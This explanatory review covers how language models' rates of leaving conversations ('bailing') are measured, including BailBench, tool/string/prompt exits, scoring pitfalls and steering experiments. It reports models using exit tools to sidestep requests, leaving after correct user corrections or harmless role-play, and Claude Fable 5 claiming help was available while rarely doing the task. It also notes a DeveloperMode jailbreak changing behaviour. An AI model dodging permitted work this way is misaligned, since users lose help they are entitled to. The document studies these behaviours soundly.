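# Bail and exit behaviour in language models: how wording and scoring change the measured rates

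## What it means for a model to leave a conversation, and how leaving is counted

A large language model, the kind of system behind ChatGPT and Claude, normally has to answer every message a user sends. It can decline a request, but if the user writes again, it will produce another reply. In some experiments, researchers give the model a way to leave the conversation and count how often it does so, which they call bailing. In *The LLM Has Left The Chat*, Ensign, Sleight and Fish (2025) reported what they believed was the first detailed academic study of bailing, done partly at Anthropic, the company that makes Claude. Their rates on real conversations ranged from under 1% to 32%, depending on the model and the kind of exit, so a bail rate is hard to interpret without knowing how it was measured.

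### Bail and refusal

A model bails when it uses an offered way to leave the current conversation. Microsoft's Bing Chat ended some conversations because an automated classifier fired, but these would not count as bails because the model itself did not use a way to leave.

A refusal is a reply that does not do what the user asked but leaves the conversation open. Ensign and colleagues also count indirect refusals, in which the model never says no but steers the conversation away from what the user evidently wants.

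Refusing concerns the request and bailing concerns the conversation, so a model can do either without the other.

| | Continues | Bails |
|---|---|---|
| **Complies** | A user asks for a bread recipe. The model writes it and ignores the exit. | A user swears at the model and tells it to fix a bug. The model fixes the bug, then takes the exit. |
| **Refuses** | A user has planted a bomb in a crowded building and wants help hiding the evidence. The model refuses and keeps talking. | A user wants to launch a fake cryptocurrency and vanish with the money. The model refuses and takes the exit. |

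The bomb case comes from Ensign and colleagues, who tried prompts until they found some that produced a refusal but no bail. They explain that a model that stays can still try to talk the user out of it. A count of refusals would miss cases where the model complies and then leaves. They estimate that bails without a refusal occur in 0 to 13% of real conversations.

A model can also announce that it is leaving when it has no exit to use. Guey, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *How AI Assistants Respond to Repeated Abuse*, gave eight recent models an ordinary task, such as debugging code, from a user who grew more abusive over five messages. After the fifth message, Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro declared an unconditional end in 24 of 48 conversations, typically with a line such as "I will leave the conversation here." These announcements are not bails, because the model had not been offered an exit.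 In four conversations with other models, the announcement came after the fourth message. The experimenters sent the fifth anyway, and only one of the four replies repeated the announcement.

Labelling all of this as refusal would hide differences in what the models do. In the same test, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 never declared an end and said in all 48 final replies that help was still available, but it did visible work on the task in only 7 of them. Guey and colleagues therefore code separately whether a model withdraws, whether it says help is still available, and whether it works on the task. They use these labels to describe the text and make no claim about internal states.

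### Why researchers count exits

Part of the interest in exits comes from AI welfare, the question of whether things can go well or badly for an AI system in a way that should matter to people. Nobody knows whether they can. At present, a user can abuse a model at length, and the model must keep replying even if it writes that it wants to stop. Robert Long of Eleos AI Research had suggested exits as one possible precaution. Ensign and colleagues follow his reasoning. They concede that consent may make no sense for a language model, but see that as a reason to gather more information.

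The rest of the interest has to do with training. Developers train models to be helpful and to refuse certain things, but Ensign and colleagues point out that they did not, at least on purpose, train models on when to leave. A pattern in the exits is then a side effect of something else, and possibly one that nobody would have gone looking for. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a small model with publicly available weights, sometimes left after a user had correctly pointed out its mistake. Some models left when a user asked for harmless role-play. (The argument is weaker for a model that ships with an exit, as Claude Opus 4 has since 2025, because the tool comes with instructions about when to use it.)

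A model may bail for reasons other than discomfort. In one version of their experiment, Ensign and colleagues invited the model to leave if it felt disrespected, upset or uncomfortable, or if it would rather switch to a new interaction for any reason. A count of exits doesn't separate these cases. They also let the model explain why it left, and Qwen once wrote that the question itself felt a bit mechanical. As the researchers note, such explanations are unreliable. The explanations also don't show whether the model has any underlying desire to leave.

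Other researchers draw stronger conclusions from exits. In the Center for AI Safety's *AI Wellbeing* (2026), Richard Ren and colleagues report that models "actively try to end bad experiences when given the chance", and that pressing a stop button correlates with their other measures of wellbeing. They do not claim that the models are conscious. Williams (2026), in *Do bots feel bad?*, reviewed that work and two related studies and concluded that the methods do not adequately separate pleasant or unpleasant states from preferences, judgements of value or role-play. The same doubt seems to apply to exits, since a model could leave a conversation out of preference or as part of a role without being in an unpleasant state.

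One remedy is to check several measures against each other. *Probing the Preferences of a Language Model* (2025) compared what models said they preferred with where they went in a virtual environment, and found robust correlations. In a second experiment, however, changing the set-up generally changed the responses. *Functional Welfare for AI Safety* (2026) applied five indicators to one of Google's Gemma models, including a frustration score from a judge model and probes of internal activity. It reports that the indicators only partly met two of its tests.

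Xiao, Dai and colleagues (2026), in *Position: AI Welfare Is Bullshit*, doubt that even perfect agreement between welfare indicators would settle much. They argue that every indicator depends on the same trainable parameters, so agreement may reflect shared training, and that no outside event would ever show a welfare measure to be wrong. This is a serious objection to inferring welfare from a bail rate, but a much weaker one to using the rate to describe behaviour, since anyone with the logs can check whether the model used the exit.

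### From an idea to a number

Researchers can't directly count how often a model "wants to leave", so they need an operationalisation, a concrete procedure that turns the idea into something countable. For exits, this involves a series of decisions, each of which can change the result.

The experimenter has to choose a context, the text the model sees before it can leave. Ensign and colleagues used real conversations from WildChat and ShareGPT, two public collections of ChatGPT transcripts, and also built BailBench, a set of 1,630 single-message prompts in 163 categories. Real conversations can give some indication of how often bails would happen in ordinary use, although the earlier replies in them come from a different model than the one being tested. BailBench covers rare situations that a sample of ordinary chats would mostly miss, but 1,460 of its prompts, about 90%, are harm-related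 requests. A 5% bail rate on BailBench therefore doesn't mean that the model would leave 5% of ordinary conversations.

The experimenter then offers the model an exit, which can be a tool it may call, a fixed word it may write, or a question inserted after a reply. In all three cases, Ensign and colleagues told the model, truthfully, that using the exit would not affect the conversation. They therefore counted choices that had no effect, which may or may not match what a model would do with an exit that worked.

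Models produce text partly at random, so a single output per prompt is a noisy measure of how often a model leaves. For each model and method, Ensign and colleagues drew ten outputs per BailBench prompt, 16,300 in total. When the method is an inserted question and the model's probabilities are accessible, researchers can instead compare the probabilities of the leave and stay answers and count a bail if leaving is more likely. The two procedures can give different results. If a model has a 40% chance of leaving and a 60% chance of staying, sampling gives about four bails in ten, and the comparison gives none.

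Researchers also have to decide what counts as a bail. Models that could leave by writing the fixed word SWITCHCONVERSATION sometimes capitalized it differently, so Ensign and colleagues ignored case when they searched for it. For the inserted question, they required the answer inside a special tag because a "yes" meant for the user's previous message might otherwise have been counted as an answer about leaving. Tool calls can be ambiguous too. As a control, they gave Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct a tool that only produced a random word, and the model used it to avoid awkward requests. Some calls to an exit tool could also be attempts to avoid a request rather than to leave the conversation.

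The unit of counting matters most when conversations are long. Suppose nine conversations have two replies each and no bails, while a tenth has 22 replies and the model would leave at 20 of them. Then 20 of the 40 replies are bails, but only one of the ten conversations contains any. Ensign and colleagues counted conversations for WildChat and ShareGPT, because a working exit would have ended a conversation at its first bail. That seems right for estimating how many conversations an exit would cut short, but it makes the rate depend on conversation length. If the chance of a bail were 1% at every reply, independently, a 20-reply conversation would contain at least one with probability $1-0.99^{20}$, or about 18%. On BailBench the unit is each sampled output, and every prompt is a single message, so conversation length does not affect the rate.

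The bail rate also depends on whether the denominator includes unreadable outputs. Suppose an experiment yields 1,000 outputs, of which 60 are bails, 540 are decisions to continue, and 400 are unreadable because they did not follow the required format or a filter blocked them. The bail rate is 6% of all outputs or 10% of readable ones. If a second model has 80 bails, 920 decisions to continue and no unreadable outputs, its rate is 8% either way, which is higher than the first model's rate if all outputs are counted but lower if only readable ones are.

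Either choice can distort the bail rate. Dividing by all outputs treats every unreadable one as a decision to continue, and if all 400 had been bails, the true rate would be 46%. Dividing by the readable outputs assumes that the missing ones would have had the same bail rate. That is doubtful when a filter blocks the most harmful prompts, because models tend to leave in response to those same prompts. Ensign and colleagues report bails as a share of all outputs and draw the unusable ones as a separate grey bar, so readers can at least see how much is missing.

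Failures on this scale do occur. *Same Rule, Different Verdicts* (2026), which studies language models as judges of Korean customer-support dialogues rather than exits, lists every failed request. A Claude Opus model failed on 394 of 1,152 requests (34%) in one part of the experiment and on 15 of 1,152 (1.3%) in another. A Claude Haiku model had no failures in either part.

### False bails

A false bail is an output that the scoring rule counts as leaving even though the model was not answering the question of whether to leave. Ensign and colleagues found false bails when they used the inserted question. For example, when a user had been asking for translations, the model sometimes translated the inserted question too, and the scoring counted the leave symbol in the translation as a bail.

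Two easily confused figures describe how bad this is. The false-positive rate is the share of cases with no reason to leave that the scoring counts as bails. The false share, which statisticians call the false discovery proportion, is the share of scored bails that are false. The table gives invented counts for two collections of conversations. To keep the arithmetic simple, the model actually bails exactly when it has a reason to.

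| | Reasons to leave are common | Reasons to leave are rare |
|---|---|---|
| Conversations | 10,000 | 10,000 |
| With a reason to leave (all real bails) | 2,000 | 100 |
| With no reason to leave | 8,000 | 9,900 |
| False bails | 160 | 198 |
| All scored bails | 2,160 | 298 |
| False-positive rate | 160 / 8,000 = 2% | 198 / 9,900 = 2% |
| False share | 160 / 2,160 = 7% | 198 / 298 = 66% |

The scoring is equally good in both columns, wrong on 2% of the conversations that should not count. But where real bails are rare, two thirds of what it finds is false, and the measured rate of 3% is three times the true rate of 1%. In general, if a fraction $b$ of conversations contain a real bail and the false-positive rate is $f$, the false share is

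$$\frac{f(1-b)}{f(1-b)+b}$$

which approaches 1 as $b$ shrinks, however small $f$ may be, so long as it is not zero. Most ordinary conversations give a model no obvious reason to leave, so a rate from real transcripts is more exposed to this than a rate from prompts chosen because some models bail on them.

Ensign and colleagues found that 1,852 of the 8,319 bails they had scored for Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on WildChat, or 22%, were false. They call these false positives, but 22% is the share of scored bails that were false, not the false-positive rate. Calculating that rate would require the number of conversations in which Qwen had no reason to leave, which is much larger and harder to establish. The false share depends on how common real bails are, so 22% describes one model on one collection of conversations. A model that really bails less often could have a much higher false share under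 the same scoring.

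## The same prompts with three different exits

Ensign and colleagues gave many proprietary and open-weight models the same BailBench prompts with each of the three kinds of exit. A model's rates often differed widely between exits, and the model also left in response to different prompts depending on the exit. If the exits all measured a single tendency to leave, its rates should have roughly agreed.

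### Where the prompts came from

The prompts go back to real conversations. Ensign and colleagues took the 8,319 WildChat cases in which Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct had bailed when asked, and looked at the reasons it gave. With the help of OpenClio, a program that sorts large collections of chats by topic, they drew up a list of situations in which a model may leave. For harmful requests they also borrowed from HarmBench, an existing test of whether models refuse such requests. They describe the list as incomplete. Some of its entries are unsurprising, but others are hard to explain:

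| Situation | What the user does |
|---|---|
| Harmful request | Asks for loan contracts that hide balloon payments in the small print |
| Role confusion | Insists on being the assistant, or asks to call the model "bro" |
| Disgust | Wants a scene about finding a six-month-old tuna sandwich |
| Emotional intensity | Wants a love letter so raw that it leaves them both gasping |
| The model's feelings | Mentions rumours of a shutdown next week and asks whether the model is scared |
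| Medical liability | Lists symptoms and asks for the safest mix of over-the-counter drugs |
| Model error | Tells the model that it is wrong, sometimes correctly |
| Missing ability | Asks a text-only model for a picture of a bee |

The collection of original conversations was too unbalanced to reuse. Sexual content appeared in 3,614 of them and was such a strong trigger that it outweighed everything else in the text. Another 728, probably all from one user, were about fish dying by farts. The rest were similar to each other, contained a lot of irrelevant text and often fitted several categories at once.

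Ensign and colleagues therefore had another model, DeepSeek R1, write ten prompts for each of 163 categories. They reviewed the prompts by hand, replaced weak ones, and reworded any that a model could mistake for an innocent request for information. They admit that the prompts can lean "comically evil" as a result. The user's intent is clear, but a model may react differently to an exaggerated villain than to a real person with a bad plan.

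BailBench includes many of its categories because one small model chose to leave in those situations when it got the inserted question. Situations that would make a model call the exit tool, but not say it wanted to leave in reply to that question, were less likely to be included. Comparisons of exits on BailBench therefore favour the inserted question.

The overall rate also depends on the mix of prompts. About nine in ten concern harmful requests, so the rate mostly reflects how a model reacts to those. In an invented example, one model leaves after 2% of the harmful requests and 20% of the other prompts, while a second leaves after 4% and 3%. Both have an overall rate of about 3.9%, although the first is nearly seven times as likely to leave after the other prompts.

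Every BailBench prompt is a single message, so the benchmark has no users who repeat a request after a refusal or become abusive over time. It also leaves out role-play, politically sensitive topics, and jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get a model to ignore its rules.

### What the model sees

The **bail tool** is a function that the model can call, just as recent models can call a web search. Before the conversation starts, the model receives a description saying that it may call the tool if it would prefer to switch to a new interaction and have its context cleared, and that calling it will help people understand the model's experiences and preferences. Ensign and colleagues avoided the phrase "end the conversation" in case its intensity deterred models from calling the tool. An output counts as a bail if it contains a call to the tool.

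The exit tool takes almost no compute to run, but it only works with models that have learned to use tools. In a long conversation, a model may also fail to recall an option described at the start. The description may change the model's behaviour even if it never calls the tool. Ensign and colleagues suggest that a model might interpret the description as an instruction to leave, and so steer the conversation towards a natural close.

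With the **bail string**, the model reads almost the same text but must write SWITCHCONVERSATION to leave. This exit takes just as little compute and works with models that can't call tools. However, writing a particular word to trigger an action may be unfamiliar to a model, and in a real product the word could be hard to remove from the text the user sees.

After the model replies, the experimenters insert the **bail prompt**, a temporary message in the user's place, announcing a pause for a "well-being check" and asking the model to answer with one of two symbols. One means that it feels good about the interaction and would like to continue, and the other means that it wants to leave. In a longer conversation, the experimenters delete the question and answer before continuing.

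A model can't forget this exit, because the question appears again after each reply. The original instructions also stay unchanged, but the method requires an extra output every time. Some models also favour whichever option comes first or last, so Ensign and colleagues ran BailBench with both orders. The false bails described earlier did not occur on BailBench, so they can't explain the differences between exits there.

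| | Bail tool | Bail string | Bail prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| When the model learns of the exit | Before the conversation | Before the conversation | After its reply |
| How it leaves | Calls the tool | Writes the word | Answers with the leave symbol |
| How it stays | Does nothing | Does nothing | Answers with the continue symbol |
| Extra computation | Almost none | Almost none | One more output per reply |
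| Typical problem | Model lacks tool training or forgets the offer | Model finds the procedure unfamiliar | Order of the options, or a false bail |

The user's message is the same in every column, but the bail prompt differs from the tool in several ways. The model sees the bail question after it has already answered or refused the user. It must then choose whether to stay or leave, whereas a model that ignores the tool is counted as staying. The question also mentions being upset or uncomfortable, which the standard tool description does not. Any of these differences could cause a gap between the two rates. The tool and the string are much more alike, so a gap between them is easier to interpret and probably has something to do with calling a function as opposed to writing a word.

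The scoring also treats misunderstandings of the bail prompt and the tool differently. A model that doesn't understand the prompt will often answer in the wrong format, which is scored as unusable. If it doesn't understand the tool, it will probably just answer the user, which is scored as a decision to stay. A low bail rate for the tool could therefore come from models misunderstanding the tool as well as from models being content to stay.

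### How far apart the rates are

Ensign and colleagues report median bail rates on BailBench of 1.7% for OpenAI's models, 2.2% for Anthropic's and 3.9% for open-weight models. Rates varied substantially between models from the same group and between exits for the same model, which these low, fairly similar medians don't show.

Chance is unlikely to account for this. The researchers put a 95% Wilson score interval around each rate. For a measured rate $\hat p$ from $n$ outputs, with $z=1.96$, it runs between

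$$\frac{\hat p+\frac{z^2}{2n}\pm z\sqrt{\frac{\hat p(1-\hat p)}{n}+\frac{z^2}{4n^2}}}{1+\frac{z^2}{n}}$$

If each of the 16,300 outputs counts as one observation, a rate of 2% has a Wilson interval from 1.8% to 2.2%. Wilson's formula is useful here because it works for rates near zero. If there were no bails, the simplest textbook formula would give an interval from 0% to 0%, which wrongly implies certainty, while Wilson's would give one from 0% to about 0.024%.

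This calculation assumes the outputs are independent, although ten of them come from each prompt. The interval is, if anything, too wide for estimating how often a model leaves on exactly these prompts, which is usually what matters when comparing exits on the same prompts. It is too narrow for estimating how often the model would leave on other prompts of the same kind. In the extreme case, where the model either always or never leaves on a given prompt, ten outputs contain no more information than one, and the interval around 2% widens to 1.4% to 2.8%. For either purpose, a gap of several percentage points is too large to be sampling noise.

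For some models, the bail rate depended heavily on the type of exit. Hermes-3-Llama-3.2-3B, a small open-weight model, left in response to nearly every sort of prompt when given the bail prompt, but not when given the tool or the string. Someone who used only the bail prompt would conclude that this model wants to leave almost every conversation. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, whose bails under the bail prompt supplied the situations for BailBench, seemed reluctant to use the tool or the string. Of the jailbreaks the experimenters put in front of the prompts, only DeveloperMode overcame this reluctance.

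Whether weakening refusals makes a model more or less likely to leave seems to depend on how the experimenter offers the exit. Ensign and colleagues tested three versions of Qwen3-8B that other developers had altered to refuse less. With some exits, the rate of bails without a refusal rose from 3% to as much as 31%, but with the bail prompt, two of the three versions left less often than the original model.

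### Different exits, different prompts

Ensign and colleagues found that the set of prompts on which a model left varied substantially between exits, so a conversion factor can't correct for the differences in rates. Such a correction might work if the exits differed only in how easy they were to use, and a model used the tool, for example, half as often as it gave the leave symbol, but on the same prompts.

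To compare patterns of leaving, they recorded how often a model left on each prompt and put these rates in a row, which they call a bail vector. On BailBench this is a list of 1,630 numbers. They then measured how similar two such lists are with the cosine similarity:

$$\cos(u,v)=\frac{\sum_i u_i v_i}{\sqrt{\sum_i u_i^2}\,\sqrt{\sum_i v_i^2}}$$

Here $u_i$ and $v_i$ are the two bail rates on prompt $i$. Since rates can't be negative, the result lies between 0, when no prompt triggers bails in both lists, and 1, when the lists are proportional. It ignores the overall level, as an invented example with four prompts shows:

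| | Exit A | Exit B | Exit C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt 1 | 80% | 40% | 0% |
| Prompt 2 | 40% | 20% | 0% |
| Prompt 3 | 0% | 0% | 80% |
| Prompt 4 | 0% | 0% | 40% |
| Overall rate | 30% | 15% | 30% |
| Cosine similarity to A | 1 | 1 | 0 |

A and C have the same overall rate, while B's is different. A and B have the same pattern, which has nothing in common with C's. A table of overall rates would therefore not show that A and C have different patterns.

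The cosine has its own weakness when the rates come from only ten outputs per prompt. Suppose a model has a 10% chance of leaving on each of 200 prompts and never leaves on the others. On any one of those 200, it has a 35% chance of producing no bails in ten attempts. If the experimenter ran the same exit twice, the expected similarity would be only about 0.53, even though nothing had changed:

$$\frac{0.1^2}{0.1^2+\frac{0.1\times0.9}{10}}=\frac{0.010}{0.019}\approx0.53$$

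So a low cosine between two exits doesn't mean much until one knows how similar two runs of the same exit would be.

Some evidence suggests that the differences are more than noise. Ensign and colleagues also varied the wording within each exit. This tended to change how often models left, but it didn't substantially change which categories of prompt they left on. Noise should have affected those comparisons too, although a category pools 100 outputs and is therefore less noisy than a single prompt. Wording seems to affect mostly how often models leave, while the kind of exit also affects which prompts they leave on.

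The researchers suspected that this had to do with where the model reads the offer. The tool and the string appear in the system prompt, the instructions a model gets before the conversation, whereas the bail prompt appears as a user message. Models may treat the two differently, and a sudden message about a well-being check might look like a trick by the user.

In their first test, they kept the bail prompt where it was but announced it in the system prompt, to give the model more reason to trust it. This did not substantially change the model's behaviour. In the second test, they moved the text of the bail prompt into the system prompt and left only a short user message that referred back to it. If placement were the explanation, the results should have looked more like those for the tool or the string. Instead, the model's pattern of leaving differed from those for the tool, the string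 and the original bail prompt.

So placement appears to have some effect, but it doesn't explain the original difference. The moved question still came after the reply and still required a choice, and either might matter more than placement. Ensign and colleagues consider the issue unresolved.

They don't think this makes the preferences unimportant. People's preferences also change with the wording of a question or a new medication, and a single genetic change can affect what someone likes. This seems right as a reply to someone who thinks only perfectly stable preferences count. But it doesn't solve the practical problem that we have three different lists of situations a model supposedly wants to leave, and no independent way to tell which is closest to the truth.

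### What a tool call may mean

The exits may disagree partly because some calls to the bail tool are made to avoid a request, like Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct's calls to the random-word tool. In one explanation of those calls, the model wrote that the tool would let it "sidestep the issue without giving any unwanted details". It added that it should check for any other reason to use the tool, and settled on deflecting the query.

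A call to the bail tool for the same reason would be closer to a refusal than to a bail, though it meets the definition of a bail. Ensign and colleagues give an example of this behaviour but no rate, so nobody can subtract such calls from Qwen's bail rate. Other models may not do the same.

Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct sometimes behaved as though it did want the bail tool to work. It called the tool, saw that nothing happened, and called it again, sometimes between 5 and 15 times, before it gave up and did what the user had asked. After 13 calls in one conversation, it wrote that all its attempts had been unsuccessful and that it would proceed with the story. The tool description had stated that a call would have no effect on the conversation, but Qwen apparently hadn't taken this in. (Small models can also get stuck in repetition, so persistence isn't proof of a strong wish to leave.)

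Qwen3-8B did understand that this was only a check, and it often wrote in its reasoning that it therefore needn't worry about the current interaction. Its calls were more like survey answers, while a call from Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct could be a failed attempt to leave. The scoring treats both the same because it records only whether an output contains a bail. This prevents 13 calls in one output from counting 13 times, but it also means that two models with equal rates may have been doing quite different things.

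### Newer models

Ensign and colleagues tested only models from 2025 or earlier. More recent results come from *Character Training for Risk-Averse Agents* (2026), in which Dhoot, Pandey and colleagues trained four open-weight models to be cautious with money and other resources. Each model learned to imitate a copy of itself whose instructions described a cautious character. To look for side effects, they ran BailBench before and after training, using the bail prompt with the leave option first and ten outputs per prompt.

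| Model | Before training | Twelve cautious versions | Version with an unrelated persona |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-9B | 0.22% | 0.40–0.79% | 0.22% |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 0.56% | 0.17–0.46% | 1.53% |
| Gemma-4-12B | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Gemma-4-31B | 0.47% | 0–0.04% | 0.79% |

Before the training, all four rates were well below the 3.9% median for the older open-weight models, and Gemma-4-12B never left. Newer models may be less likely to leave, but four models from two families are a small sample, and the 3.9% median covers a different selection of models.

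Dhoot and colleagues call the rates negligible throughout, which is fair in absolute terms, but some changed a lot relative to the original models' rates. Gemma-4-31B bailed in about 77 of 16,300 outputs, compared with no more than about 7 in any cautious version. Every cautious version of Qwen3.5-9B bailed more often than the original. Training a model to be careful with resources evidently affects how it answers a question about leaving, but the direction of the effect differs between models.

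Dhoot and colleagues used only the bail prompt. Hermes left almost every conversation when given that exit, but not when given the others. A newer model could show the reverse, so even Gemma-4-12B's 0% bail rate with the prompt doesn't establish that it would ignore a bail tool.

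## Changing the words, the order and the request for reasons

Even with a single kind of exit, a model's bail rate depends on how the experimenter words the offer. Ensign and colleagues rewrote the tool's description in eleven ways, the string's in eleven and the bail prompt in nine, and compared each version's bail rates with the original's. They also swapped the order of the two options in the bail prompt. In a later study by a different author, requiring a model to explain its choice, or forbidding it to, changed the bail rate severalfold.

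### Rewording the offer

| What changes | Tool and string | Bail prompt |
|---|---|---|
| What leaving means | Replaces "switch to a new interaction" with "end this chat", "disconnect from this user" or "terminate this instance" | Makes the same three replacements |
| Cleared context | Drops the remark that the model's context will be cleared | Drops the same remark |
| Reasons for leaving | Adds feeling disrespected, upset or uncomfortable | Drops those feelings, or drops "for any reason" |
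| Lack of effect | Drops the statement that leaving won't affect the conversation | Drops the same statement |
| Purpose | Drops the statement that the choice helps people understand the model | Drops the same statement |
| Explanation | Adds an invitation to write about the choice | Drops that invitation |
| Name of the exit | Renames the tool or word to match each of the three replacements | (no name to change) |

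Ensign and colleagues had avoided mentioning the end of the conversation in case it deterred models from bailing. When they tried "end this chat", the results were mixed, and the bail rate rose for some models and exits. No fixed factor therefore converts rates measured with one wording into rates for the other.

A rewording could even change which model appears more likely to leave. In an invented example, changing the wording to "end this chat" raises one model's exit rate from 4% to 8% and lowers another's from 6% to 3%. This reverses their order, and neither wording is more correct than the other.

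The replacement phrases also offer the model different things. Switching to a new interaction suggests that the model will carry on elsewhere, while ending the chat does not. Disconnecting from this user implies that the user is the problem, which makes little sense if the model just can't do what the user asked. Terminating this instance sounds like a kind of death, at least if the model identifies with the instance. A model could consistently want one of these and not the others, so a gap between the rates for two phrases isn't necessarily a sign of inconsistency.

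Comparing "end this chat" with the original wording also mixes two changes, because the replacement removes the remark about cleared context too. A cleaner comparison is with the version that keeps "switch to a new interaction" and drops only that remark. The versions that rename the tool help in a similar way. Without them, the tool's description would offer to terminate the instance while its name still referred to switching conversations.

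Adding a mention of feelings such as being upset to the tool's description, or removing it from the bail prompt, makes the two offers more alike and could narrow the gap between their rates. But rewording mostly didn't change which categories of prompt models left on, so it probably can't explain why a model leaves on different prompts with different exits. Mentioning feelings could also raise the rate, by encouraging a model that thought it needed a good reason to leave, or lower it, by discouraging one that has no such feelings and would just prefer something else.

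The statement that leaving has no effect could also raise or lower the exit rate. A model might leave more readily because it isn't abandoning anyone, or stay because leaving achieves nothing. Removing the statement should change the rate most for a model that takes it in. Qwen3-8B did, but Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct sometimes did not, so removing it may make little difference for the second model. The drawback of removing it is that the experimenter then relies on the model to assume, falsely, that leaving has an effect.

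If none of the 31 rewordings affected a particular model, one or two would still differ from the original by chance at the usual 95% level. A change that moves many models' rates in the same direction is therefore more convincing than one that makes a large difference in a single model.

### The order of the options

Some models pick an option more often because of its position, so Ensign and colleagues ran the bail prompt in both orders, swapping the options in the main text and in the reminder at the end. The order can have a large effect. On 59 harmless prompts, Hermes-3-Llama-3.2-3B left about 59% of the time when the leave option came first and 11% when it came second.

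Ensign and colleagues found that a model's bias can change with the set of prompts or their wording, so researchers cannot measure it once and remove it from later results. Claude 3.5 Haiku, one of Anthropic's smaller models, favoured one position on some BailBench prompts and the opposite position on others. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct's bias reversed when the researchers removed the mention of feeling disrespected, upset or uncomfortable and asked only whether the model would prefer to switch.

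A common remedy is to run both orders and average the results, as Ensign and colleagues did when they compared bail rates with refusal rates. This treats the two orders equally, but it doesn't recover the rate that the model would have without the bias. Suppose a model would leave in a fraction $b$ of cases on the merits, but in a fraction $p$ of cases it ignores the question and picks the first option. Its measured rates are then

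$$r_{\text{leave first}}=(1-p)b+p,\qquad r_{\text{continue first}}=(1-p)b$$

and their average is $(1-p)b+p/2$. With $b=2\%$ and $p=10\%$, the two rates are 11.8% and 1.8%, and the average is 6.8%, more than three times the rate on the merits. Picking by position pulls the average towards 50%, which is a serious distortion when real bails are rare.

In this simple case, the gap between the two orders equals $p$, so dividing the lower rate by $1-p$ removes the bias and gives back 2%. But if the bias changes direction between prompts, as Claude 3.5 Haiku's did, the gap can disappear from the totals. The next table uses the same invented figures, except that the model now favours the last option on half of the prompts.

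| | Leave option first | Continue option first |
|---|---|---|
| Prompts where it favours the first option | 11.8% | 1.8% |
| Prompts where it favours the last option | 1.8% | 11.8% |
| All prompts | 6.8% | 6.8% |

Order made a difference that the bottom row doesn't show, and the 6.8% in that row is not how often the model left. Finding the bias requires comparing the two orders on the same prompts, or at least within categories.

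Qwen's reversal causes a different problem, because the result of a wording test can depend on which option comes first. Suppose the original wording gives a bail rate of 6% with the leave option first and 4% with it second, while a new wording gives 4% and 6%. The new wording then appears to cut bails by a third when the leave option comes first and to raise them by half when the continue option does. Averaged over both orders, the rate is 5% for either wording. Dhoot and colleagues, who found that the newer models they tested almost never left, ran only the version with the leave option first, so their rates might look different with the options swapped.

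### Requiring or forbidding an explanation

The original bail prompt includes a request for the model's reasons, and the answers showed Ensign and colleagues that Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct occasionally objected to the question itself. Asking for reasons may also change the choice. The later study tested this on Gemma-3-12B, an open-weight model from Google. In each run, the model answered a BailBench prompt and then the bail prompt. The author ran all 1,630 prompts in both orders, with ten samples of each, for a total of 32,600 runs, and kept only the cases in which the order didn't change the outcome, about 16,000. The published description doesn't make clear whether half the runs were lost or whether nearly all of the 16,300 possible pairs agreed and each pair was counted once. The author then sorted the cases by whether the model had refused the request and whether it left, dropping unclear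 ones.

Keeping only cases where the model makes the same decision in both orders helps collect clear examples, but it can distort the estimated bail rate. For example, if a model bails 20% of the time in either order and one output from each order is paired at random, both outputs are bails in 4% of pairs and both are decisions to continue in 64%. The bail rate among the pairs that agree is therefore only about 6%, even though the model has no order bias.

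The author wanted the clear examples in order to look inside the model. As Gemma processes text, each of its layers produces a long list of numbers, called activations. The author recorded the activations at layer 31 at the very end of the bail prompt, just before the model began its answer. Averaging these over groups of cases gave two directions, one for leaving and one for refusing:

$$d_{\text{bail}}=\bar h(\text{complied, left})-\bar h(\text{complied, continued})$$

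$$d_{\text{refuse}}=\bar h(\text{refused, continued})-\bar h(\text{complied, continued})$$

Here $\bar h$ is the average activation in a group. The first direction compares only cases where the model complied, so a difference in refusals can't produce it. The second compares only cases where the model continued. Researchers can test a direction by steering, which means adding a multiple of it to the activations while the model writes and watching what changes. At first, each direction affected both behaviours.

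To separate them, the author turned to a sparse autoencoder, a second network that breaks activations down into many features, each of which ideally corresponds to something recognisable in the text. One feature strongly changed how often Gemma left while hardly affecting how often it refused. The author removed this feature's component from the refusal direction:

$$d'_{\text{refuse}}=d_{\text{refuse}}-\frac{d_{\text{refuse}}\cdot f}{f\cdot f}\,f$$

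where $f$ is the feature's direction. Steering along the new refusal direction then changed refusals while leaving bails mostly alone.

One of the two results is weaker evidence than the other that bailing and refusing are separate. In the main experiment, the author steered the bail feature only while Gemma answered the bail prompt, and counted refusals in its earlier reply to the user. The steering could not have changed that reply because it was already written. The result for the refusal direction is more informative, because the author steered the first reply and then measured what Gemma did afterwards. It suggests that Gemma's decision to leave doesn't simply follow from having refused.

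To find out what the bail feature represents, the author looked at the passages that activated it most in WildChat and the Pile, a large collection of text for training language models. They were mostly explanatory writing, such as definitions, policies and answers to frequently asked questions, and had no obvious connection with discomfort. This suggested that explaining something might itself make the model more likely to leave.

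To test this, the author stopped steering and changed only the instructions in the bail prompt. In the original, an explanation was optional. In one new version, the model had to answer with only the leave or continue symbol, and the bail rate fell by about half. In the other, it had to explain its reasoning before answering, and the rate more than doubled. The rate was therefore more than four times as high when an explanation was required as when it was forbidden, with the same model, kind of exit and user messages.

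This is good evidence that the request for an explanation matters, but it doesn't establish why. A model that must explain itself also writes more text before it answers, and that text becomes part of what it responds to. A sentence about how harmful the request was makes "leave" a natural way to finish. It would help to test a version in which the model answers first and explains afterwards, and another in which it writes a passage of similar length about something unrelated. If the rate rose only when the explanation came first, the content of the explanation would be the likely cause. If it also rose when the explanation came second, expecting to justify the choice would be enough to raise it.

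The author suggested that explaining puts the model in a more reflective stance, from which it is harder to justify continuing a harmful conversation. Explaining might do this by making the model attend more to the harmful request, but a rough test with 50 samples found no sign of that. Steering the bail feature strongly up or down changed the bail rate a great deal, but the share of attention going to the first exchange stayed at about 23 to 24% with or without steering. The feature seems to affect what the model does with the request after attending to it, though how is still unknown.

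The author also ran the set-up on Kimi K2-Thinking, a model that writes out its reasoning before it answers. In most bails, the reasoning was about safety rules and concluded that the request had violated the model's principles, so leaving was the appropriate response. The author was most interested in cases where Kimi complied and then left, and found only a few in thousands of runs. In one, Kimi had written a revolutionary manifesto and decided that leaving would be "more thematically consistent", which looks more like staying in character than wanting to get away.

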